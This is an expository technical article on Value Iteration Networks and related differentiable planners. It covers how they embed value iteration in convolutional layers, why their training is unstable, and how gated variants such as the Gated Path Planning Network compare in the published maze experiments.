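# Value Iteration Networks and Other Differentiable Planners: Why They Are Hard to Train and What Has Been Tried Instead

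## Value iteration, neural networks and training through a planner

A Value Iteration Network (VIN) is a neural network with a planning algorithm built into its layers. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design for tasks such as finding a route across a map. The network takes an image of the map as input, performs a computation close to a classical planning algorithm, and outputs a move. Gradients can pass through every step of that computation, so the planner can be trained by the same method as an image classifier. Any network with this property is called a differentiable planner.

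Such networks are often hard to train. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) found in *Gated Path Planning Networks* that VINs swung between high and low performance from epoch to epoch, reached different final performance depending on the random seed, and sometimes diverged after small changes to the hyperparameters. Much of the later work looks for non-linear functions that are expressive enough to plan but still easy enough to train.

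### Markov decision processes and value iteration

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem using states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, and probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ afterwards. On a map, the states are cells and the actions are moves. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, keeps infinite sums finite and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state.

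If the optimal values were available, acting well would be easy: in each state, pick the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what follows. The Bellman update turns this observation into a way of computing the values. It replaces the current estimate $V_n$ with

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V_n(s')\, P(s'|s,a) \Big).$$

Value iteration repeats the update over all states until the values stop changing. It works from any starting guess because each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 updates guarantee that the largest error is below a hundredth of its original size.

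In a simple example, an agent is in a corridor of five cells, with the goal in cell 5 at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into a wall. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, so the value of cell 5 stays 0. All other moves give no reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
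| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After update 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A fifth update changes nothing. The largest error in the table is 1 at the start, then 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0 after each of the four updates. The first three updates shrink it by exactly the minimum guaranteed, and the fourth removes it.

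Information about the goal moves one cell to the left per update. During the third update, both moves from cell 1 still score zero, so a planner that stopped there would have no basis for sending the agent right. Tamar and colleagues state the general rule that if each update uses only adjacent cells, a goal $L$ steps away needs at least $L$ updates to influence the choice of action.

In the corridor, discounting only makes short routes worth more than long ones, but it can produce a bad policy when moves carry costs. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give the example of six states in a line, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5 and a cost of $x+1$ for a move from state $x$. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 15. Pushing against the wall at state 0 forever costs 1 per step, which is infinite in total. With a discount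 factor of 0.9, however, pushing against the wall forever costs only 10, while walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so the "optimal" discounted policy never leaves state 0.

Georgiev and colleagues describe Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard shortest-path method, as an efficient version of value iteration. On one of their grid problems, Dijkstra's algorithm took about 2.5 milliseconds and value iteration took 56. Value iteration is still attractive inside a neural network because it does the same arithmetic in every cell at every update, with no queue of cells to manage, and neural networks already contain an operation of that kind.

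### Convolution, recurrence and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the non-linearity, a stack of layers could only compute weighted sums of the original inputs, which a single layer can already do. The Bellman update has its own non-linearity, the maximum over actions.

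A convolution is a layer that slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across a grid and computes a weighted sum of the neighbourhood at each cell. The weights are the same everywhere, so a kernel three cells wide and three high needs nine weights per input channel, whatever the size of the map. In the corridor, a kernel with weights (0, 0, 0.9) for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour returns 0.9 times the value on the right. When applied to the values after update 2, it gives 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.9 in cell 3, which are the scores for moving right in update 3. The kernel size $F$ also sets how far information can travel in one convolution. A kernel of width 3 reaches one cell in each direction, and one of width 11 reaches five.

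A recurrent network applies the same weights again and again. It keeps a hidden state $h$, and in the plainest version each step computes

$$h_t = \sigma(W^h h_{t-1} + W^x x_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, the matrices $W^h$ and $W^x$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights, and $\sigma$ is the non-linearity. Value iteration has this form too, with the table of values as the hidden state and the rewards as an input that stays the same at every step. A VIN exploits both resemblances, to convolution and to recurrence.

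Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation makes this computation efficient by working back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply the effect of each step by the effect of the step before.

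Those multiplications cause trouble in deep networks. Suppose each step multiplies a single number by $w$. After 100 steps, the effect of the first number on the last is $w^{100}$, which is about 0.00003 for $w = 0.9$ and nearly 14,000 for $w = 1.1$. In a real network, matrices and the slopes of the non-linearity take the place of $w$, but the same thing tends to happen. A vanishing gradient provides almost no information about how to improve the early steps, while an exploding one changes the weights far too much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) recount in *Highway Value Iteration Networks* that in the 1980s this limited recurrent networks to problems spanning fewer than ten time steps. The eventual solution was to add a path that carries information through the network nearly unchanged, first in the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and later in very deep image classifiers.

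The difficulty is hard to avoid in planners because planning for distant goals requires a very deep network. With a kernel of width 3, a goal 200 moves away requires 200 updates. Wider kernels reduce the number of updates, but each update then has more weights to learn.

### Where the training signal comes from

In imitation learning, an expert supplies the correct action for each example, and the network learns to reproduce it. For their grid maps, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random maps and used an exact planner to compute seven shortest paths on each. Every cell along a path became a training example, labelled with one of eight directions. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it requires an existing way to solve the task. The experiments therefore test whether a network can learn to plan on problems that can already be solved without one.

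Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent acts, observes the rewards, and adjusts its policy to make rewarding behaviour more likely. In Tamar and colleagues' version, the agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole, and −0.01 for any other move. An untrained agent moves at random, so on a hard map it has almost no chance of reaching the goal. They therefore used a curriculum, starting with goals one step away and moving the goal further off as the agent improved.

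When a planner fails to train with reinforcement learning, the cause might be poor exploration or noisy rewards rather than the architecture. Lee and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by training and testing on every cell of each maze at once, without sampling routes.

### Measures of planning performance

The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal, and the optimality rate is the share in which it does so by a shortest path. Papers differ in the details of these measures, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Tamar and colleagues counted a run as a success if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allowed as many steps as the maze has cells, which leaves room for long detours.

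A network's accuracy on single moves is a poor substitute for either rate. If an agent picked the right move 99% of the time and could never recover from an error, it would complete a 30-move route only 74% of the time. In practice, some errors matter more than others, and a move that differs from the expert's may be harmless because several routes are often equally short. On the 28×28 maps of Tamar and colleagues, the VIN disagreed with the expert on 11% of moves and reached the goal in 97% of runs, while a network without a planner disagreed on 9% of moves and reached the goal in 76.6% of runs.

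The usual measure of a task's difficulty is its shortest path length, the fewest moves from start to goal. Map size can be a misleading measure. In an empty 100×100 grid with moves in four directions, no two cells are more than 198 moves apart, but Wang and colleagues used test mazes of that size with shortest paths of up to 1,800 moves. Success rates averaged over all tasks can hide a sharp drop on those with long paths.

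### Why build a planner into a network

A reactive network maps the observation directly to an action, without explicit planning. It can do well on its training maps by memorising what to do there. A planner should work on a new map because the procedure stays the same and only the positions of the walls and the goal change.

Tamar and colleagues tested this on maps that the networks had never seen. The VIN's success rate was 99.6% on 8×8 maps, 99.3% on 16×16 and 97% on 28×28, while a reactive convolutional network's fell from 97.9% to 87.6% and then 74.2%. With reinforcement learning on 16×16 maps, the VIN reached 82.5% and the reactive network 33.1%, even though the reactive network had twice as many training iterations. The reactive networks still succeeded on about three out of four new 28×28 maps, which is far too many for memorisation alone to explain. They had presumably learned rules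 of thumb, such as heading for the goal and stepping around the nearest obstacle, which fail more often as routes get longer.

The advantage also depends on whether the task requires planning. Tamar and colleagues trained a VIN to follow links through a children's edition of Wikipedia to a target article. Starting from the root page, where the category names help show which link to follow, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the reactive baseline on 1,025. Starting from random pages, where the agent may have to go back up before going down another branch, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 and the baseline on 304.

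Tamar and colleagues concede that a rich enough reactive network with enough data could learn the right action for every map. They argue for the VIN because of its inductive bias, the assumptions in an architecture that make some solutions easier to learn than others. To test this, they gave each of the VIN's updates its own weights. The modified network can compute everything the original can, but its success rate on 16×16 maps was 95.6%, compared with 99.3% for the original. With a fifth of the training data, the rates were 91.9% and 98.2%.

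### Expressivity and trainability

An architecture's expressivity is the range of functions it can represent with some setting of its weights. Its trainability is how reliably gradient descent finds a good setting. A proof of expressivity shows that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) cautions, about its own theorems, that what a network can learn from a given starting point is typically less than what it can express.

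A network can have more capacity than another and still be harder to train. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) compared plain recurrent networks with gated ones, which have learned switches that decide what to keep and what to overwrite at each step. Collins and colleagues tuned each architecture with hundreds to thousands of training runs per task and found that all of them could store about five bits of information per weight. The plain networks could store slightly more than the gated ones but were far harder to train. Many researchers had previously taken the better results of gated networks as a sign of greater power.

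Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can also fail to learn a computation that they are able to represent. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training it got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a larger model did no better. The same small architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first spelled out the intermediate steps and then gradually dropped them, which shows that suitable weights existed. Standard training got stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, before it had learned the middle digits.

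Checking whether a path connects two nodes in a graph is closer to planning. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can do this correctly whenever the shortest paths between connected nodes are at most $3^L$ steps long, or nine steps for two layers. They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, where no path is longer than nine steps. Ye and colleagues traced the failure to the models predicting a connection when both nodes had many neighbours. Training on graphs with paths too long for the model encouraged this shortcut, and removing those graphs led the models to learn the real algorithm.

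Most tests of differentiable planners, like the first half of that experiment, use new mazes from the same generator that produced the training mazes. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a network has not memorised its maps, but much weaker evidence that it has learned to plan.

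## How a Value Iteration Network plans

Value iteration requires known rewards and transition probabilities. The network designed by Tamar and colleagues computes rewards from its input, stores transitions in its weights, and runs a fixed number of Bellman-like updates on the resulting problem. An output layer then turns the values into a move. Training evaluates only how good the network's moves are and provides no true rewards or transition probabilities for this internal problem.

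### From the map to a move

On the grid maps, the input is an image with two channels. One channel has a 1 in every obstacle cell, and the other has a 1 in the goal cell. A small convolutional network converts the image into a reward map $\bar R$, with one number per cell. The network has two layers with kernels of width 3, so a cell's reward can depend on anything within two cells of it.

The planner itself begins with a convolution that computes a score for every latent action in every cell. A latent action is the network's internal counterpart of a move, and each one has its own channel. Lee and colleagues write the update with separate weights for rewards and values. With the neighbours of cell $(i,j)$ indexed by their offsets $p$ and $q$, it reads

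$$\bar Q^{(k)}_a(i,j) = \sum_{p,q} \Big( W^R_{a,p,q}\, \bar R(i+p,\, j+q) + W^V_{a,p,q}\, \bar V^{(k-1)}(i+p,\, j+q) \Big),$$

$$\bar V^{(k)}(i,j) = \max_a \bar Q^{(k)}_a(i,j).$$

The value map $\bar V^{(0)}$ is zero everywhere. For a kernel of width 3, the offsets run from −1 to 1. The weights $W^V$ replace the discounted transition probabilities $\gamma P(s'|s,a)$, so the formula has no separate discount factor. The reward network computes the reward for each cell, and the weights $W^R$ determine which cells' rewards count toward an action's value.

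The second line takes the maximum over the channels in each cell, whereas maximum layers in image classifiers normally compare neighbouring pixels within one channel. The network then stacks the new value map with the reward map and applies the same convolution and maximum again, for $K$ updates in all.

The network uses the agent's position only after planning. It reads the scores $\bar Q_a$ in the agent's cell and discards the rest, because the best move from a cell depends only on the values around it. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these scores for each real move, then turns the sums into move probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. The planner computes scores for every cell at once, so training examples with different positions on the same map can share one run.

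For the grid maps, Tamar and colleagues used ten latent actions, although the agent had only eight moves. Excluding bias terms, the layer dimensions give 4,050 weights for the reward network, 180 for the planner and 80 for the output layer. The planner uses the same 180 weights for all $K$ updates.

### The corridor as kernel weights

The five-cell corridor from the previous section needs two latent actions and kernels three cells wide and one high. If the reward map is 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere, and positions beyond the ends count as zero, the following weights reproduce the two moves. Each triple gives the weights for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour.

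| Latent action | Reward weights $W^R$ | Value weights $W^V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| Right | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.9) |

In the first update, moving right from cell 4 scores 1, the reward of cell 5, and moving left scores 0, so the new value of cell 4 is 1. In the second update, moving right from cell 3 scores 0.9, and the values continue to spread one cell to the left with each update. After four updates, moving right from cell 1 scores 0.729 and moving left scores 0, as in exact value iteration.

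If the output layer passes these two scores on unchanged, the softmax gives moving right a probability of 67%. If the layer multiplies them by 10, the probability is 99.9%. The network can learn such a multiplier, so it can strongly favor one action even when the difference in value is small.

Near the goal, the network's values differ from the true ones. In the real corridor, entering cell 5 ends the task. The network applies the same kernels in every cell, including cell 5, so in its version of the corridor an agent can step back to cell 4 and collect the reward again. As the number of updates grows, the values approach those in the last row below.

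| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Network's values | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |

The values in cells 1 to 4 are about 5.3 times too high, but moving right still has the higher score in each cell, so the policy is optimal even though the network computed values for the wrong problem.

### The latent MDP

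The network internally solves a problem called its latent MDP. Tamar and colleagues assume only that some MDP exists whose optimal plan contains useful information about the real task, and the network learns one during training. The loss measures only whether the latent MDP leads to the right moves, so it doesn't have to match the real problem.

The weights are also unconstrained. Wang and colleagues point out that the entries of the transition kernel need not be probabilities or sum to one, so they can be negative. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, adds that the separate weights for rewards and values can describe very different transitions. For example, a latent action could combine the reward of the cell to the left with the value of the cell to the right, which no physical move could do. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning via Recurrent Convolutional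 Neural Networks* (2017) presents a similar network whose filter values correspond directly to transition probabilities.

This freedom removes the guarantee that the values will converge. In a VIN, the value weights of a latent action can add up to more than 1, and the values may then grow with every update. This happens in the corridor if 0.9 is replaced with 1.1, because the value passed back and forth between cells 4 and 5 increases each time.

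Tamar and colleagues plotted a reward map from a trained VIN. It was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The resulting values rose towards the goal along routes around the obstacles. The latent MDP therefore gave a large penalty for entering an obstacle cell, although the real task required avoiding those cells altogether. The general VIN design allows the transitions to depend on the map, but the grid-world networks used one fixed kernel, which causes problems in larger mazes.

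The alternative is to learn a model of the real environment first and then plan with it. Tamar and colleagues argue that errors in such a model can severely degrade the policy, whereas end-to-end training can adjust the latent MDP to reduce their effect. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early work that reused the VIN, also uses it to keep errors in separately estimated transitions and rewards from affecting the plan.

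### Choosing the number of updates

Tamar and colleagues increased the number of updates, $K$, with the size of the map so that information about the goal could reach every cell. They used 10 for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28. With moves in eight directions, crossing an empty 28×28 map takes at most 27 moves, so 36 updates leave some room for detours. A winding maze of the same size would need many more updates.

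The extra updates add computation but no weights. Tamar and colleagues tried a hierarchical version that plans on a coarse copy of the map first, which reduced the number of updates on 28×28 maps to 16.

### Results on new grid maps

The baselines were two reactive networks. One had five convolutional layers and was modelled on a system that had learned to play Atari games. The other was a fully convolutional network with three layers. The kernels in its first layer covered the whole map so that information about the goal could reach every cell at once. The table gives the success rates that Tamar and colleagues measured on new maps, with the share of single moves that differed from the expert's in brackets.

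| Map size | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2%) | 97.3% (1%) |
| 16×16 | 99.3% (5%) | 87.6% (10%) | 88.3% (7%) |
| 28×28 | 97% (11%) | 74.2% (13%) | 76.6% (9%) |

On 16×16 maps, the fully convolutional network was almost as accurate as the VIN on single moves, but it failed on 11.7% of the tasks, compared with 0.7% for the VIN. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN makes its errors on less important parts of the route, while the reactive networks learn the parts that are easy to predict but still fail to complete the route. When a network did reach the goal, its path was close to the shortest, with an average difference in length below 0.1 for every network and map size.

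The VIN outperformed the fully convolutional network with far fewer weights. On 28×28 maps, the entire VIN had about 4,300 weights, while the first layer of the fully convolutional network alone had about 900,000, in 150 kernels that were each 55 cells wide and high. But the VIN's computation was also much deeper, which could explain its advantage. To address this, Tamar and colleagues gave each update its own weights, which lowered the success rate, as described in the previous section. They did not test a network that repeats a different update, with shared weights but without the maximum over actions. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of repeating local updates than for that of value iteration in particular.

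In the reinforcement learning runs, the agent had four moves, and the curriculum advanced from goals $n$ steps away to goals $n+1$ steps away once the average discounted return exceeded $1 - n/35$. On new 8×8 maps, the VIN succeeded in 90.9% of runs, compared with 86.9% for a reactive convolutional network. On 16×16 maps, the VIN's success rate was 82.5%, well below the 99.3% it achieved by imitation, although the two tasks were not identical.

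### Terrain images, physical control and web pages

In the grid worlds, the obstacles are marked in the input. For a harder test of the reward network, Tamar and colleagues used overhead photographs of Mars. They divided each photograph into a 16×16 grid and counted a cell as an obstacle if its terrain sloped 10 degrees or more. The slopes came from separate elevation data that the network never received, so it had to learn which ground to avoid from only the photographs and the expert's routes.

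After training on 10,000 image patches without obstacle labels, the VIN reached the goal on 84.8% of new patches. Tamar and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true obstacle labels and ran an exact planner on its predictions, which succeeded on 90.3%. They did not report results for a reactive network on this task, so the VIN's result is better evidence that it can learn rewards from images than that planning helps.

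In the continuous control task, the network had to apply forces to steer a particle with inertia around obstacles. Value iteration cannot handle continuous positions directly, so the VIN planned on a coarse 16×16 map. It then passed the values from a 5×5 patch around the particle to further layers, which computed the forces. The training method, guided policy search, finds a controller for each map and then trains the network to imitate those controllers.

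| | Average final distance to goal, 200 training maps | Average final distance to goal, 40 new maps |
|---|---|---|
| VIN | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Reactive network | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The reactive network lost much more accuracy on new maps than the VIN did. However, because there were so few training maps, Tamar and colleagues set the VIN's initial transition weights by hand to those of ordinary grid moves. For a move to the north-west, for example, the kernel had $\gamma$ in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The VIN still had to learn the reward map, but it did not have to learn from scratch how each move changes position.

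In the web navigation task on the children's edition of Wikipedia, a short query described the target page. The VIN planned on a small graph of top-level categories, which made up less than 3% of the site. The graph's links served as fixed transitions, and pages that resembled the query received higher rewards.

Tamar and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on the full Wikipedia, with 4.8 million pages, using the children's edition as the planning graph. The VIN's first choice of link was wrong in 50.6% of cases, compared with 52.0% for the reactive baseline. But the correct link was missing from the VIN's top four choices in 26.1% of cases, compared with 24.4% for the baseline. To speed up training, they first learned the rewards with no planning updates, then held the rewards fixed while they trained the rest of the model with four planning updates.

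Across these tasks, VINs did better than reactive networks on problems they had not seen in training, especially when routes were long. But the problems were small, with grids no larger than 28×28 and, in the main grid tests, no more than 36 updates per planner. Except in the reinforcement learning runs, the networks learned from examples of good behaviour. Tamar and colleagues described the design as simple to train, but later work on mazes found its training unstable.

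### Early systems that reused the planner

"Value Iteration Networks", by Tamar and colleagues, won a best paper award at NIPS 2016, and other researchers soon built the planner into larger systems. Much of this work addressed a limitation of the original grid tests, in which the network received the whole map and the agent's exact position.

Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, joined a planner based on the VIN to a network that builds a map from a robot's camera images. They used a hierarchical version of the VIN because they considered the plain one impractical for long routes. The system learned from shortest paths, with no separate training signal for the map. In a simulated building not used in training, it came within three steps of the goal in 80.0% of runs with colour images, compared with 69.5% for an LSTM without a planner.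 With depth images, the planner made little difference (89.3% with it and 88.5% without).

An agent that sees only its immediate surroundings also has to remember where it has been. In *Memory Augmented Control Networks*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2017) fed the planner's value maps to a network that learned to read and write an external memory. On 16×16 maps, this combination succeeded in 96.3% of runs. The VIN alone never succeeded, and a memory network with ordinary convolutional layers in place of the planner succeeded in 0.12%.

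*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) addresses the case where a robot has a map but does not know its position on it. One part of the network keeps a belief, a probability for each possible position, and updates it after every action and observation. Another part runs value iteration and weights the resulting action scores by the belief. The network is a trainable version of QMDP, an existing approximate planning algorithm. Unlike the original VIN, it passes its transition weights through a softmax, which forces them to be probabilities.

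Even so, its latent MDP did not have to be accurate. In 29×29 mazes, the network succeeded in 98.0% of runs, while the QMDP algorithm succeeded in only 63.2% with a correct model of the maze. The network had learned from QMDP's successful runs. Karkus and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an "incorrect" model that compensated for QMDP's weaknesses as an approximate algorithm. The advantage disappeared when they included QMDP's failures in the training data.

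A trained network can also run more updates than it was trained with, because all the updates share the same weights. A network trained on random 30×30 grids with 90 updates succeeded in 40.8% of runs on a 100×101 map of a real research building. Without retraining, the rate rose to 83.4% with 180 updates and 94.4% with 450. On a smaller, 41×83 map of another building, the success rate rose from 86.2% with 90 updates to 96.0% with 180, but fell to 91.4% with 450. In exact value iteration, further updates bring the values closer to the optimum, but in a learned latent MDP they can make the policy worse.

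## Unstable training and the switch to gated updates

Lee and colleagues attributed the VIN's unreliable training to the form of its update and tested this by replacing it with an LSTM update. The new network trained more steadily and usually found better routes, but it no longer computed anything that could be read as a value.

### The VIN as a recurrent network

Like value iteration itself, a VIN has the form of a recurrent network, with the values as its state and the rewards as a constant input. It is an unusual recurrent network. Its state holds one number per cell, while other recurrent networks often have hundreds. Each cell receives information only from its neighbours, through kernels that Tamar and colleagues fixed at three cells wide. The non-linearity is a maximum over channels, which recurrent networks rarely use.

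Recurrent networks without gates are known to have vanishing and exploding gradients, and Lee and colleagues suspected that the VIN had the same problem. They published no gradient measurements, so their case depends on how well the gated replacement works.

### The gated update

The Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN) still applies one convolutional update to every cell, over and over, with the same weights. But each cell now has a hidden state $h$ and a memory $c$, with 150 numbers in each. In the networks that Lee and colleagues trained, an update starts with a convolution of kernel size $F$ that condenses the hidden states in the surrounding patch into a single number $u$. The LSTM then combines $u$ with the cell's own hidden state and memory:

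$$c^{(k)} = g_f \odot c^{(k-1)} + g_i \odot \tilde c, \qquad h^{(k)} = g_o \odot \tanh\big(c^{(k)}\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The LSTM computes three gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed new content $\tilde c$ from $u$ and $h^{(k-1)}$. The forget gate $g_f$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $g_i$ how much new content to add, and the output gate $g_o$ how much of the memory to pass to the hidden state.

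A forget gate close to 1 carries information through many updates almost unchanged. At 0.99, 74% of a stored number remains after 30 updates, and the gradient along that path shrinks by the same factor. The hidden state also stays between −1 and 1, whatever the weights are. A VIN's values have no such limit and can grow about 190,000-fold in 30 updates if the value weights add up to 1.5.

The general GPPN formula adds the map again at every update, as the VIN does with its reward map. Preliminary tests showed little benefit from this, so the trained networks used the map only to set the initial hidden state and memory. Later updates could use only the information about the walls that remained in memory.

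After the last update, a linear layer and a softmax convert each cell's hidden state into move probabilities. Before that, no channel corresponds to an action, and the GPPN has no reward map or discount factor. Tamar and colleagues could plot a VIN's values and see them rise towards the goal, but the 300 numbers in each GPPN cell have no assigned meaning. Some uses of the VIN also depend on what its parts mean. For the particle task, Tamar and colleagues wrote ordinary grid moves into the transition kernel by hand, and a GPPN has no such kernel. QMDP-Net averages action values over the positions where the robot might be, which makes sense for expected rewards but is harder to justify for a GPPN's outputs.

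### Mazes, movement rules and network sizes

Lee and colleagues first generated mazes with exactly one route between any two cells. They then drew a random probability for each maze and removed each wall with that probability. The mazes ranged from winding corridors to almost open space. Most were 15×15 cells, with 25,000 mazes for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. They used Dijkstra's algorithm to compute the correct moves for every cell.

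The experiments used three movement rules. Under NEWS, the agent moves north, east, west or south. Under Moore, it can move to any of the eight surrounding cells. Under Differential Drive, it has a heading, and at each step it either moves one cell forward or turns 90 degrees. The goal then includes a heading too, so the agent may have to turn after reaching the right cell.

Lee and colleagues trained both networks for 30 epochs at each of 25 combinations of $K$ (5, 10, 15, 20 or 30) and $F$ (3, 5, 7, 9 or 11). For each run, they kept the version that did best on the validation mazes. This favours a network whose performance swings between epochs, because they could pick a version from one of its good epochs.

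An LSTM needs roughly four times as many weights as a plain update with a state of the same size. To compensate, Lee and colleagues gave the GPPN a hidden size of 150 and the VIN 600 latent actions, but the match was loose. Based on the layer sizes in their released code, the best GPPN on NEWS mazes has about 519,000 weights and the best VIN has about 35,000. Two layers that set the GPPN's initial state account for about 405,000 of its weights. The parts that repeat at every update are closer in size, with about 110,000 weights in the GPPN and 30,000 in the VIN.

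### Kernel size and planning depth

The table gives the optimality rates on new 15×15 mazes, with the best number of updates for each kernel size.

| Kernel size $F$ | VIN, NEWS | GPPN, NEWS | VIN, Moore | GPPN, Moore | VIN, Diff. Drive | GPPN, Diff. Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4% | 97.6% | 90.5% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 98.6% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 92.7% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 92.2% | 99.1% |
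| 9 | 86.8% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| 11 | 87.6% | 99.2% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 87.9% | 99.2% |

The GPPN did better than the VIN in every comparison except Differential Drive with the smallest kernel. It also benefited from wider kernels, while the VIN's results peaked at a width of 3 or 5 and then declined.

Expressivity can't explain that decline. A kernel of width 11 can copy any kernel of width 3 by setting its outer weights to zero, so at the same depth the wider VIN can represent every plan that the narrower one can. The failure is starkest on Differential Drive mazes, where these are the optimality rates at each depth:

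| Updates $K$ | VIN, $F=3$ | VIN, $F=11$ | GPPN, $F=11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.8% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 64.4% | 97.4% |
| 15 | 96.7% | 23.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 22.3% | 98.9% |
| 30 | 98.4% | diverged | 99.2% |

With 20 updates, the wide VIN can score 97.7% with the right weights, but training found weights that score 22.3%. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the results got worse as $K$ increased, and extra updates add no weights. The deepest wide VINs also diverged even though training capped the size of the gradients, a standard way to keep them from exploding.

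Extra depth could hurt narrow VINs too. On NEWS mazes with $F=3$, the VIN's optimality rate fell from 93.4% with 20 updates to 71.2% with 30. At 20 updates the VIN was about as good as exact value iteration, which scored 94.2% in a separate comparison. Unlike the VIN, exact value iteration could only have improved with further updates.

Information still has to travel across the maze in a gated network. With five updates and a kernel size of $F=3$, the GPPN scored only 66.2% on NEWS mazes and the VIN 55.6%. With $F=11$, the GPPN reached 93.0% in five updates, close to the VIN's best result of 93.9%, which took 20. Wider kernels can therefore substitute for depth if the network can learn to use them.

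A planner that works at only a few settings takes many training runs to tune. The VIN reached an optimality rate of 95% at none of the 25 settings for NEWS, two of the 25 for Moore and six of the 25 for Differential Drive. The GPPN reached that rate at 19, 19 and 18 settings, respectively.

### Random seeds, learning rates and reruns

Lee and colleagues trained each network three times on 100,000 mazes to measure sensitivity to the random seed, using the best kernel size for each depth. On NEWS mazes, the standard deviation of the VIN's validation optimality was between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points, depending on depth. The GPPN's was never above 0.1. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and using the best kernel sizes leaves out the settings where the VIN was least stable. Still, the gap between the networks was much larger than the spread. With 20 updates, the VIN averaged 94.3%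 and the GPPN 99.7%.

A second comparison used seven runs of each network, with 20 updates and half the usual hidden size. The VIN had kernels of width 3 and the GPPN kernels of width 11.

| | VIN, average optimality | VIN, standard deviation | GPPN, average optimality | GPPN, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 85.8% | 6.6 | 98.9% | 0.2 |
| Differential Drive | 97.8% | 0.1 | 98.1% | 0.9 |

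The VIN was very sensitive to the seed on NEWS mazes, but on Differential Drive its results varied less across seeds than the GPPN's. How sensitive an architecture is to the seed therefore depends on the task and, judging by the earlier tables, on kernel size and depth.

Lee and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. On Moore mazes, they obtained the following optimality rates:

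| Learning rate | VIN | GPPN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 77.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.001 | 85.9% | 98.8% |
| 0.005 | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 2.0% |

"Gated Path Planning Networks" concludes that the GPPN is less sensitive than the VIN to the learning rate. This is clearly true when the rate is too low. But when the rate rose from 0.001 to 0.005, the GPPN lost 16.6 points and the VIN lost 10.7, and at 0.01 neither network learned anything useful. On NEWS mazes, the VIN was the more sensitive of the two, falling from 92.0% at 0.001 to 38.1% at 0.005.

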